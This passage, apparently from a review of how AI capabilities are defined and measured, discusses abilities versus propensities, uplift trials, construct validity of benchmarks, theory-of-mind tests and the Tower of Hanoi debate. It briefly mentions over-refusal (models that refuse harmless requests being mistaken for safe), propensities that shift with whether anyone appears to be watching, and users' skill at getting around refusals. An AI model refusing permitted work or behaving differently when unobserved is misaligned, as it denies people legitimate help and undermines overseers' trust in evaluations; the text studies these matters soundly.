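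Removing a filter leaves the model unchanged, because the filter is outside the network. Refusal training, which is also often called a safeguard, changes the parameters, so by Harding and Sharadin's convention it produces a new model. Results from the version before that training are therefore only indirect evidence about the version that the public uses.

### Skills that do not fit the pattern

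A good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses is still able to make such putts. So being able to do something cannot simply mean that you would succeed if you tried. Harding and Sharadin avoid this problem because they require only that attempts reliably succeed, and one miss does not make someone unreliable.

The word "reliably" creates the opposite problem for rare feats. Vetter and Jaster point out that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, his record time, although he almost always fails when he tries. A model that finds a serious security flaw once in a hundred attempts is more like Bolt than the golfer. Jaster has since proposed that people have an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to. Somebody has to set that proportion, which can vary from one ability to another.

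Other abilities do not depend on trying. Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, mentions the small movements that a cyclist makes to keep her balance on a wet road, with no time to decide on them. A language model may likewise use a skill as part of doing something else. If it correctly answers an English question using facts it has encountered only in Bengali text, it has in some sense carried information from one language to the other, but its output is aimed at answering the question. A test for attempts to translate would miss this ability.

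Harmful mistakes do not fit the definition either. If a model tries to write good code but leaves security flaws in it, those flaws would not count as successes, because the model was not trying to produce them. Its developer should still want to know about the flaws. The conditional analysis is much less useful for accidents than for things a user might want a model to do.

One alternative is to define abilities by success alone, without mentioning trying. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) treats the abilities of artificial systems as "multi-track dispositions to succeed", meaning dispositions that can show themselves in more than one way. It is difficult to decide when such a disposition should lead to success. Vetter and Jaster consider the proposal that an ability is a disposition to do something successfully whenever one does it at all. Bolt can run 100 metres in 5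 seconds by that standard, because if he ever did so, he would have done it successfully. Harding and Sharadin avoid this result because an output can be directed at a task and still fail.

### Where changing the input is not enough

Harding and Sharadin also list limits of their own test. The test requires some changes to the input that matter and some that do not, but for certain tasks almost every change matters. In translation, for example, rewording a sentence may call for a different translation. When testers suspect that a model has memorised a question, it is also unclear how much they must reword it to be sure it is new to the model.

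The test cannot distinguish two abilities that would always produce the same output. Some philosophers want to know whether a model really understands what it reads or only tracks which words tend to occur together, but no change to the input can show which is true if both would lead to the same answers in every condition. Even when two explanations predict different outputs, testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and they know less about how a model works than psychologists know about the people they test.

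In such cases, Harding and Sharadin think researchers may have to look inside the network. For example, researchers know that the one-layer network adds by rotating numbers around a circle, so they don't have to guess from its answers whether it is adding. But nobody has a comparable account of how a large commercial model writes malware, so testers still depend mostly on the model's outputs.

### What a person can do with a model

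"The model can write malware" and "a person can write malware using the model" are different claims, and either can be true without the other. Harding and Sharadin give the example of a model that cannot create malware itself but that inexperienced programmers can use to create it. The model might explain one step at a time while the programmers test the pieces and fit them together. Conversely, a model might write working malware only when given a prompt that no beginner would think of, or it might mix good answers with bad ones and a beginner couldn't tell which were which. Harding and Sharadin leave the general relation between the two kinds of ability to other work.

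Tests of a model's upper limit are about the first claim. *Uplift* trials are about the second, because they compare how well people do a task with and without an AI system. Voudouris and colleagues object that the result depends even more on the people than on the system. It varies with the size of the team, its members' personalities and motivation, and what they know about getting around refusals, so it is unclear whether a trial measures the system or the team.

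That is a good reason not to treat the result of an uplift trial as a fact about the model alone. It is a weaker objection to the trials themselves, because a government worried about attacks by amateurs wants to know what amateurs can do. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but it does not make student volunteers behave like determined criminals, so the conclusion still depends on how closely the participants resemble the people the government is worried about.

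The conditions relevant to an upper-limit test also depend on which users are being considered. The AI Security Institute distinguishes malicious users by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and their access to computing power. A prompt that took a team of specialists three months to find shows what a state might get out of the model, but probably not what a lone teenager would. So a finding that experts can bring out a dangerous ability is compatible with a trial in which beginners do no better with the model than without it.

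### Mapping the conditions instead of searching for the best

Voudouris and colleagues want to measure a model's performance across many conditions instead of searching for one good set. They regard a capability as a disposition and judge its strength by how the probability of success changes as a task becomes more demanding. For arithmetic, a tester would vary the number of digits, the number of steps and the amount of carrying, and record how often the model succeeds at each level. The tester might find that the model is reliable up to six steps, after which its success rate drops quickly. This is more informative than "it can add" because it also helps predict how the model will do on untested sums.

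They treat willingness separately, as a propensity, which depends on incentives such as whether a request seems justified or whether anyone appears to be watching. A model that always refuses can have a strong capability and a weak propensity, so Lehrer's problem hardly arises. Vetter and Jaster would answer that this account describes dispositions, not abilities in the ordinary sense, because it implies that Betty has the capability to add while she is in a coma.

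On this basis Voudouris and colleagues criticise adversarial testing as a way to measure propensities. These tests sample a tiny region of possible conditions, chosen because it is likely to produce bad behaviour. A single harmful answer does not show whether the model would give it in many ordinary situations or only under elaborate provocation. The criticism applies to anyone who presents that answer as evidence of how the model usually behaves, but not to a tester who claims only that an attacker could get it, since one example is enough to show that.

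Mapping could also help where testing is too dangerous. Engineers estimate the load at which a beam will fail without breaking it, and Voudouris and colleagues hope that testers could similarly measure a model on harmless tasks and extrapolate to harmful ones with the same structure. Identifying what the two kinds of task have in common is hard. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows which features make a mathematical problem or a cyberattack difficult for a language model. Without that knowledge, testers can still look for a prompt that works, but they can't draw the map.

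## "Ability" as a trait behind the test scores

To map the conditions in which a model succeeds, testers need a way to measure how hard each task is. Psychologists have long faced the same problem when testing people. They treat an ability as a lasting trait that explains a person's scores on many tests and predicts their scores on tests they have not yet taken.

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare this with the high jump. Knowing that an athlete has cleared 85 per cent of their attempts doesn't let us predict the next jump unless we also know how high the bars were. But if we know that the athlete can clear two metres, we can predict that they will fail at three.

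Harding and Sharadin's definition can tell us whether a model can add without mentioning any other task. A claim that a model is good at *reasoning* is much broader. It covers number puzzles, syllogisms, legal arguments and many tasks that nobody has tested. Psychologists call a trait of this kind, which they cannot measure directly as they would measure height, a *construct*. To infer it from test scores, they often assume that

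x = Lf + e

where x is a list of one test taker's scores, f is the test taker's level on each of a few traits, L is a table of how strongly each test depends on each trait, and e is everything peculiar to a single test, such as a confusing instruction.

Suppose two mathematics tests depend on a mathematical trait with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, and a history test depends on it with a strength of 0.1. If all the scores are on a standard scale and the tests have nothing else in common, the two mathematics tests will correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, but their correlations with the history test will be only 0.09 and 0.08. Psychologists check that tests of one trait agree with each other (*convergent validity*) and that they agree with each other more than with tests of other traits (*discriminant validity*).

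### Three accounts of a valid test

Researchers can accept all this and still disagree about what makes a test a valid measure of a trait. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts.

On the *causal* account, which Borsboom defended in 2004, a test measures a trait only if the trait exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets this condition because temperature exists and changes in it make the liquid rise or fall. A benchmark measures a network's reasoning in this sense only if the network contains a reasoning ability that produces its answers.

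A thought experiment by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, helps explain the appeal of this view. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up recorded observations and gets 83 per cent of a test right. The other calculates the distance from Newton's laws and gets 76 per cent right, because it ignores air resistance. Anyone who equates understanding with the score must prefer the first program, but someone who treats the score only as evidence of what is inside the program can prefer the second.

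The *inferential* account, which Messick proposed in 1989 and Kane later refined, holds that a test is valid to the extent that evidence supports the conclusions people draw from its scores and the decisions they base on them. A company might be justified in using a programming benchmark to choose an assistant for its engineers, but not in using the same score to let a model change its software unsupervised. Judging either use doesn't require establishing that programming ability exists inside the network.

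According to the *nomological* account, which Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955, a trait gets its meaning from a network of relations to other traits and to tests. Reasoning, for example, is whatever has the expected relations to memory, to tests with syllogisms and number sequences, and so on. A test of reasoning is valid if its scores show those relations.

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account for language models. The causal account requires evidence that hardly exists, since researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow matters such as addition or facts about Paris, but not for anything as broad as reasoning. The inferential account doesn't require this evidence, but it helps little in working out what reasoning is. Kane himself accepted that conclusions about such abstract traits usually need a network to support them. Networks are also easier to build for models than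 for people, because psychologists can rarely give the same people dozens of tests, but researchers can easily run more benchmarks on the same model.

### Reasoning as an example

Freiesleben would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. Its hierarchy has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and at the top a general factor that psychologists often interpret as general intelligence.

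Researchers would build a benchmark for each reasoning task, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. They would check that its items represent the task, that its scores agree with those from other benchmarks for the same task and, if people will use it to predict performance in real work, that it predicts that performance. They would then combine the task scores into a reasoning score by taking a weighted average. Finally, they would compare many models to see whether reasoning scores rise with working-memory scores, as the theory predicts, and are unrelated to emotional-intelligence scores.

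If models with excellent reasoning scores turn out to have poor working memory, either the benchmarks are bad or the human theory does not fit language models. Researchers can't tell which from the scores alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. Researchers can also revise the theoretical network, but that changes what they mean by "reasoning". Two laboratories with different theoretical networks could therefore agree on every score but disagree about whether a model reasons well.

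### Replies from the other two accounts

Borsboom replies that correlations, however large, are never enough to show that a test measures a trait, because scores can rise together for reasons unrelated to it. Scores on two reasoning benchmarks may correlate because the training data contained both, or because both use multiple choice. Freiesleben answers that a real common cause would also produce correlations, so a network that fits the data is at least necessary for a valid measure. This condition can rule out bad measures, but meeting it doesn't prove that a benchmark measures reasoning.

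Defenders of the causal account can also point to the small network that adds by rotation, where researchers did find what produces the answers. Researchers have not done the same for reasoning, but this gap in present research doesn't settle what a valid test is. A strict defender could conclude that nobody can yet measure reasoning in language models. Freiesleben considers this too restrictive, because talk of abilities helps people describe and predict what models do.

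The best reply for the inferential account is that people usually test models to decide something. A firm that wants a model to fill in tax forms needs evidence that a high score predicts correct forms, and a full theory of reasoning would add little. Freiesleben's procedure includes this check, and he grants that the inferential tradition will be more useful once attention turns to the legal and ethical consequences of scores. Safety testing already has such consequences, since a score can influence whether a company releases a model. The decision to release therefore needs its own justification, even if a network can clarify what "reasoning" means in a safety report.

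### What benchmark makers check

Few benchmark makers meet the standards of any of these accounts. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the articles, 78.2 per cent defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, so about six in ten benchmarks had no agreed definition. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately.

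Convenient test items can also misrepresent an ability. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam that pupils take without a calculator. Its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a high score is a poor predictor of how well a model will handle larger numbers.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether benchmarks agree in the way their names suggest. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. If reasoning and knowledge are separate traits, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but in general they did not. Two bias benchmarks, or two refusal benchmarks, often ranked the models quite differently. The researchers do not conclude that these benchmarks are badly made, since bias may be several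 different things.

How a benchmark was scored sometimes mattered more than its subject. Benchmarks that used another language model to grade free answers tended to agree with each other, whatever they were supposed to measure. When scored by accuracy, BBQ, a popular bias test, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In a typical BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that merely reasons badly, so a company that reports only this score hasn't shown much about bias.

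### Model size and the general factor

Scores on ability benchmarks might all correlate because stronger models do better on everything, an effect that Desai and colleagues did not remove. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes an earlier attempt by Ilić and Gignac to fit traits from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory to the scores of 591 models. Their initial model did not fit acceptably. In the version that did, a general factor accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in scores. This is a serious problem for Freiesleben's choice of starting point, but not for the nomological account itself, which allows for a different network.

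Kearns suspected that such general factors largely stand in for model size. Developers can raise nearly every score by increasing a model's parameter count, which has no equivalent in people. Kearns therefore let each trait depend on the logarithm of the parameter count and on influences specific to the model. Kearns also modelled scores as rising with the traits along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, since no score can exceed 100 per cent. The analysis used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks.

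The table gives the share of the common variation in scores that the two largest traits explain in three of the statistical models Kearns compared:

| Relation between traits and scores | Model size included? | Largest trait | Second largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | No | 72% | 16% |
| S-shaped curve | No | 41% | 37% |
| S-shaped curve | Yes | 41% | 36% |

Kearns presents the disappearance of the dominant trait in the last row as an advantage of the full method. But the trait had already disappeared in the row above, which used no information about size, so the curve seems to have caused the disappearance. The main traits in the full method also still correlated with size.

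Kearns then left out one task at a time and predicted the best models' scores on it from their traits. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method that ignores measurement error and 3.56 for predictions from size alone. The gap between the first two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Both methods beat size alone, which suggests that the traits contain useful information. But if the shape of a curve can determine whether there is one dominant trait or two large ones, researchers should not assume that each trait corresponds to something inside the networks.

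### Rating tasks by what they demand

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start with the tasks instead of extracting traits from a large group of models. They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or above, to rate what a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it involves.

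The scale for the amount of work separates how much work a task involves from how much skill it requires, which an accuracy score mixes up. As with exact match on long answers, getting ten easy sums all correct is harder than getting one correct, but requires no more mathematical skill.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all the scales, and on a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people. To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues select the questions on which no other demand is rated higher than the demand for that ability. They plot the model's success rate at each level of that demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

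Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science, so it should answer about half the questions at that level correctly, a larger share of easier ones and a smaller share of harder ones. Its accuracy on the selected questions was 62 per cent. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40 per cent, but its ability would still be 4.3. A tester can also measure a single model without comparing it to others, whereas the traits in Kearns's analysis depend on which models are in the collection.

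The ratings show that many benchmarks test more, or less, than their makers intended. A civil service exam meant to measure logical reasoning also made considerable demands on most of the other abilities. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. Among the 15 models tested, knowledge depended mostly on size. Models trained to write out their reasoning did better in logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, on questions about other people's minds, though there were only about 300 such questions.

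Suppose a model's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues would predict that the model will fail because its second ability is too low. This explanation is informative only when other questions have already established the model's level, because the prediction could then have been wrong.

Zhou and colleagues tested such predictions with a program that uses a question's demand ratings to estimate whether a particular model will answer it correctly. They measured how well the program separated successes from failures, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On familiar kinds of task it scored 0.84, as did a language model fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the question's text. On tasks left out of training, the program scored 0.81 and the fine-tuned model 0.79. When whole benchmarks were left out, the program's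 score fell to 0.75 but stayed clearly above the fine-tuned model's. The program learned from the demand ratings and the model's past successes, not from the 18 ability levels, so these results support the scales more directly than the profiles.

Separating the abilities is also difficult, because questions that demand one often demand others. Prunty and colleagues began with 18 abilities relevant to work and had two language models rate the demands of nearly 20,000 questions. They dropped two abilities on which the ratings disagreed, then merged the remaining 16 into eight because questions so often demanded them together. If a model has a low level on a merged ability, an employer can't tell which component it lacks.

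### Propensities and the ideal band

A model's success can also depend on what it tends to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) measure such propensities separately from ability. One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30, and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The average winnings are $10, $15 and $5, so the $30 option is best for someone who wants the highest average. A reckless model may choose the $500 option and an overcautious one the $10, even if both can calculate these averages.

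Extra ability does not make a model worse at a task, since it can leave the surplus unused. But a stronger tendency changes what it chooses, so too much can be as bad as too little. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question an *ideal band*, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u. For an ability or propensity θ, the probabilities of success are

ability: P = σ(a(θ − l))

propensity: P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

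where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a sets how steep the curve is, and A makes the highest probability equal to 1. With a = 1.4 and a band from −2 to 4, the formulas give these results:

| Level (θ) | Success if θ is an ability | Success if θ is a propensity |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1% | 2% |
| −2 | 50% | 51% |
| 1 | 99% | 100% |
| 4 | over 99% | 51% |
| 7 | over 99% | 2% |

As the upper limit goes to infinity, the second formula becomes the first, so an ability is the special case of a trait that a system can't have too much of. Each question has its own band, so a degree of caution that suits one choice may be too high or too low for another.

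To keep differences in ability out of the results, the researchers wrote roughly 250 easy questions for each of four propensities: preference for red over blue, caution about risk, sociability, and readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge. They used prompts to push 12 models towards one extreme or the other. In most cases the measured propensity followed the prompt closely, but Nemotron, an Nvidia model, hardly responded to prompts about sociability. Without such prompts, Llama 3.2 was strongly inclined to take risks.

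Adding ratings for propensities to Zhou's ratings for abilities improved predictions only a little. On six ordinary benchmarks, the measure of separation rose by 0.019 when the benchmark was new to the predictor and by a negligible 0.0015 when it was not. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks where a model acts on its own, but they have not tested this.

Refusal may be a more important example for safety. Desai and colleagues found that models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on answering harmless ones. A developer who looked only at the first score could mistake an overcautious model for a safe one.

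### Whether human names mislead

Psychologists devised the names of most of these traits to describe people. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) call it "an ontological error" to treat a model's score on a human test as strong evidence of a human-like trait. They want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI, which may measure traits that people do not have.

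Prunty and colleagues explain why tests designed for people can fail with machines. An employer testing an applicant's expertise can assume the applicant has the basic abilities nearly all adults share. A model may know far more than any applicant and still lack one of these abilities. Its score may also be inflated because its training data included the test questions.

Freiesleben defends starting from human theories on the grounds that technical definitions should stay close to ordinary use, since people will interpret a word like "reasoning" in the human way whatever researchers intend. That is also the strongest reason for caution, because someone who hears that a colleague reasons well will also expect a decent memory and sound judgement in unfamiliar cases. If abilities are related differently in language models, the word will lead people to expect things that the scores do not support.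 This risk seems real, given that the human theory failed to fit 591 models and that reasoning benchmarks were only weakly separated from knowledge benchmarks.

Renaming the factors would not remove this problem. A label such as "Factor 2" would not mislead anyone, but it would not help a hospital choose a model. As a compromise, Zhou and colleagues keep words such as "reasoning" and "comprehension", leave out "working memory" and "processing speed" as unhelpful for AI, and describe each level with sample questions. Readers can then check what level 4 in logical reasoning involves instead of assuming it means what it would for a person. The descriptions still give no reason to expect anything the researchers did not measure.

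## What one success or one failure shows

Few models come with a profile built from thousands of rated questions. People usually infer that a model has an ability from one impressive result, or that it lacks one from an embarrassing mistake. If an ability is just a good score on a particular benchmark, either result is conclusive for that benchmark. If it is reliable success under suitable conditions, a success is much stronger evidence than a failure. If it is a lasting trait, neither is strong evidence until we know what produced it.

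### Forty stories about false beliefs

A dispute about theory of mind that began in February 2023 shows how far these views can diverge. In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave several models 40 false-belief tasks of two kinds. In one kind, Sam finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn. She can't see inside it, and the model has to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of". The other kind resembles the story of Maxi's chocolate. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box, and the model has to say where John thinks the cat is.

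The first version of GPT-3 (May 2020) solved about 40 per cent of the tasks. GPT-3.5 (November 2022) solved 90 per cent, about as many as seven-year-olds do, and GPT-4 (March 2023) solved 95 per cent. Kosinski suggested that something like theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of better language skills. Anyone who disagreed seemed to face a dilemma, because psychologists had used such tasks for decades to show that children have theory of mind.

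Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, replied that GPT-3.5 had not really passed. Ullman made eight small changes to the stories about Sam and the cat, each of which should have changed the answer:

| Change to the story | Probability GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has told her what is in the bag | 97% |
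| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers instead of in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat, and John believes him | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

These figures are for questions about what Sam, John or Mark believes. When Ullman asked instead what Sam loves eating, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn in the story with the transparent bag. An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported the opposite, apparently because of a stray double space in the prompt.

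Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a good average. Suppose a machine answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261. We would suspect that it had memorised the small products, rather than credit it with knowing 99 per cent of multiplication.

### Kosinski's reply and the stricter test

Kosinski answered that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures don't prove that a model lacks an ability or show how often it fails. He added that GPT-3.5 might have failed with the transparent bag because it did not understand transparency. That is a fair point about two of the eight changes, but it doesn't explain the failures involving Mark, who moved the cat himself, or the label Sam wrote.

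Kosinski also made the test much harder. In the revised version, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, each task includes a false-belief story and three controls in which the character should have a true belief, for example because Sam has looked in the bag. Each of these four stories also appears with the two objects or places swapped, making eight in total. Each story comes with two prompts, one about the facts and one about the belief, and a model solves the task only if it gets all 16 right. A model that chose at random between the two candidate words would solve a task about once in 65,000 attempts.

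GPT-3.5's score fell from 90 to 60 per cent when Kosinski revised the stories, then to 20 per cent when he added the controls. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 still solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds in earlier studies, though those studies usually used more lenient scoring.

In terms of the conditional analysis, the controls show whether a model was trying to report Sam's belief. GPT-3.5 often kept answering "chocolate" whatever Sam had seen or heard, so its correct answers to the original stories are weak evidence that it could report his belief. GPT-4's answers usually changed when they should have.

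Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, suspect that developers had trained newer models on such tasks, because performance improved so suddenly. But the scoring could explain much of the jump. If mistakes on the 16 prompts were independent, scores of 20 and 75 per cent would correspond to getting about 90 and 98 per cent of single prompts right. They are probably not independent, since a model that misreads one control is likely to misread others. Either way, it would be useful to test models as Pang and colleagues propose, on tasks with a radically different pattern, not just new names and objects in the old one.

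### Newer models and tests without stories

Models have since become much better at handling changes like Ullman's. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, January 2026) reports results on stories based on seven of those changes. The stories were new because newer models might have trained on the originals. A Claude model that reasoned step by step before answering got full marks on five of the seven. With the reasoning switched off, it lost marks on four of those five.

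Every model failed on stories in which an object lay in plain view. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin then moves the flower to a suitcase. Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The researchers count that as wrong because Adu would see the flower on coming in. But until then Adu does believe the flower is on the chest, so Claude's answer is weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

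*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) replaces the question-and-answer format with tasks in which a model is told which beliefs to produce and can move people and objects between rooms. For instance, to make Olivia believe that a clock is still in the cupboard, a model could send her out before moving it. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 per cent of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants, though its performance varied more than theirs between settings such as a hospital and a wedding. The human participants used a click-and-drag display, so their test was not quite the same as the models'.

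*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used games in which players do better if they anticipate their opponent. In one, an employee repeatedly chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points with a plain prompt and 27.8, about the human level, when it first had to predict the employer's choice.

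A tester who had used only the plain prompt would have underestimated GPT-4.1. But the better prompt also raised a DeepSeek model's earnings from 18.0 to 25.1, although its predictions were no better than chance, and it raised the earnings of a Gemini model that predicted worse than chance. Judged by earnings alone, all three models would have seemed better at predicting the employer's choices, but accurate predictions can't explain the DeepSeek and Gemini gains. Across the groups, players who changed their choice more often tended to earn more, which may partly explain them.

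### What produces the right answer

Ullman expected later models to pass the altered stories, but argued that we could still doubt that they had theory of mind, because people judge minds partly by the process behind the behaviour. We feel free to ignore a motion-activated recording of "have a nice day", but not a person who says it. This argument is close to the causal account of validity.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, November 2026) examines how two open models, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-2-27B, solve such a task. The researchers ran pairs of stories that differed in one respect, copied the output of a single attention head from one run into the other, and measured how much the answer shifted. One group of heads in the middle layers responded to whether a belief was out of date, and a later group retrieved the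 answer.

Much the same heads as in the middle group also responded when a photograph showed a food truck in a street it had since left, and when a line of Python code had copied a list that later changed, so the group was not specific to beliefs. The researchers then took the signal for "out of date" from one kind of task in Qwen and added it to another. On belief stories, the signal from photographs shifted the answer 111 per cent as much as the signal from beliefs themselves, and the signal from code 75 per cent as much. Transfer in other directions was weaker, with code signals having only 23 per cent of the full effect on questions about photographs.

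These results are evidence against the idea that the two models just recall familiar stories, though the models may still rely on some very abstract template. The results also show no sign of a mechanism devoted to reasoning about minds, whereas one region of the human brain responds more strongly to false beliefs than to false photographs. Sahin and colleagues stress that belief-specific mechanisms may exist elsewhere in the networks.

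If theory of mind is defined by benchmark scores, GPT-4 had most of it in 2023. On the conditional analysis, GPT-4 could infer simple false beliefs, and GPT-5 can also cause them. We don't yet know whether any of these models has theory of mind in the psychologists' sense, which also covers intentions, desires and beliefs about beliefs. A good next test would be a story in which Alice and Bob hold different outdated beliefs about which of three places an object is in. To solve it, a model would have to keep track of who believes what, not just detect that something is out of date.

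### Right answers by another route

In two other cases, a single extra test undermined a success. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) examined models, including Google's BERT, that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models did well on a standard benchmark. The researchers suspected that the models were mostly checking whether the two sentences shared words, and wrote pairs for which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", but the models usually answered that it did. They scored far below chance on such pairs.

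On the benchmark view, the models could still do the original test. On the conditional analysis, they were not attempting inference, because their answers followed word overlap even when the meaning changed. A trait theorist would agree that the benchmark had measured the wrong thing. The views differ only over whether the original score was an achievement.

Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 could tell cause from effect in 97 per cent of the pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, in a well-known dataset. When shown parts of entries from the dataset, GPT-4 could also fill in more than half of what was missing, so it had evidently memorised much of the dataset.

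Memorisation is weaker evidence against an ability than the word-overlap result, because a model that has memorised the answers may also be able to work them out. But it means we can't infer from the 97 per cent result whether GPT-4 could have done so, and on either the conditional or the trait view we can't yet say whether it has the ability. Testing it on pairs drawn from discoveries made after its training would help to settle the question.

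### Puzzles that grow too long

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Shojaee and colleagues in June 2025, makes the best-known argument from failure. It compared "reasoning" models, trained to write out long chains of thought, with similar models that answer more directly, using four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

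The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, and both scored zero on the hardest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning at length, nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but its accuracy dropped steeply at around eight and reached zero by ten. It also failed a river-crossing puzzle with only three pairs of travellers, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the reasoning models only delay the collapse in accuracy and have the same fundamental limits as the ordinary models.

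*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply mostly written by the model Claude Opus, objects that the study did not separate reasoning "from typing". The models had to list every move, and a long enough list exceeds their output limit. Some of the larger river crossings also had no solution, so every model had to fail them. When the reply's human author asked for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one that worked.

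The point about unsolvable puzzles is correct, but the limit on output explains less. If a move takes about ten tokens, a solution for ten disks needs about 10,000, and the models were allowed 64,000. A solution would necessarily exceed the limit only at about 13 disks, though a model could run out of tokens with fewer disks if it went through the whole list of moves several times before answering.

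Small slips could produce an early collapse without any shortage of space. If a model makes each move correctly 99 per cent of the time, and one mistake spoils the solution, its chances are as follows:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

The same arithmetic makes steady progress look like a jump under exact-match scoring. A collapse at eight disks therefore need not mean that the model has lost the method. But the arithmetic can't explain the failure on the river crossing, where 99 per cent accuracy per move would give a perfect 11-move solution nine times in ten.

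*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a July 2025 re-test by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, partly supported each side. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could solve it in stages, which removes most of the pressure on answer length. But when the team used only solvable river crossings, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. All these results are for models from the first half of 2025, which much stronger ones have since replaced, so the sizes at which accuracy collapsed are not evidence about the limits of current models.

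If the ability is to list every move of the Tower of Hanoi without help, the original study measured it, and those models lacked it beyond a certain number of disks. If success under suitable conditions is enough, a model that writes a correct program can solve the puzzle, at least when it has a computer to run the program on. The program is weaker evidence of reasoning as a trait, because the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses and the model may be recalling a solution. A more informative test would show the model random positions with many disks and ask only for the next move. A model that has the method should succeed without a long answer. To rule out recall, the tester could repeat this with a new puzzle with unfamiliar rules.

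### Why a model may fail at what it can do

In 2024 the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf applied Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to such cases. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, report three reasons they give for a competent model's failure:

- *Auxiliary task demands:* the test requires something besides the ability in question, such as copying out a thousand moves without a slip.
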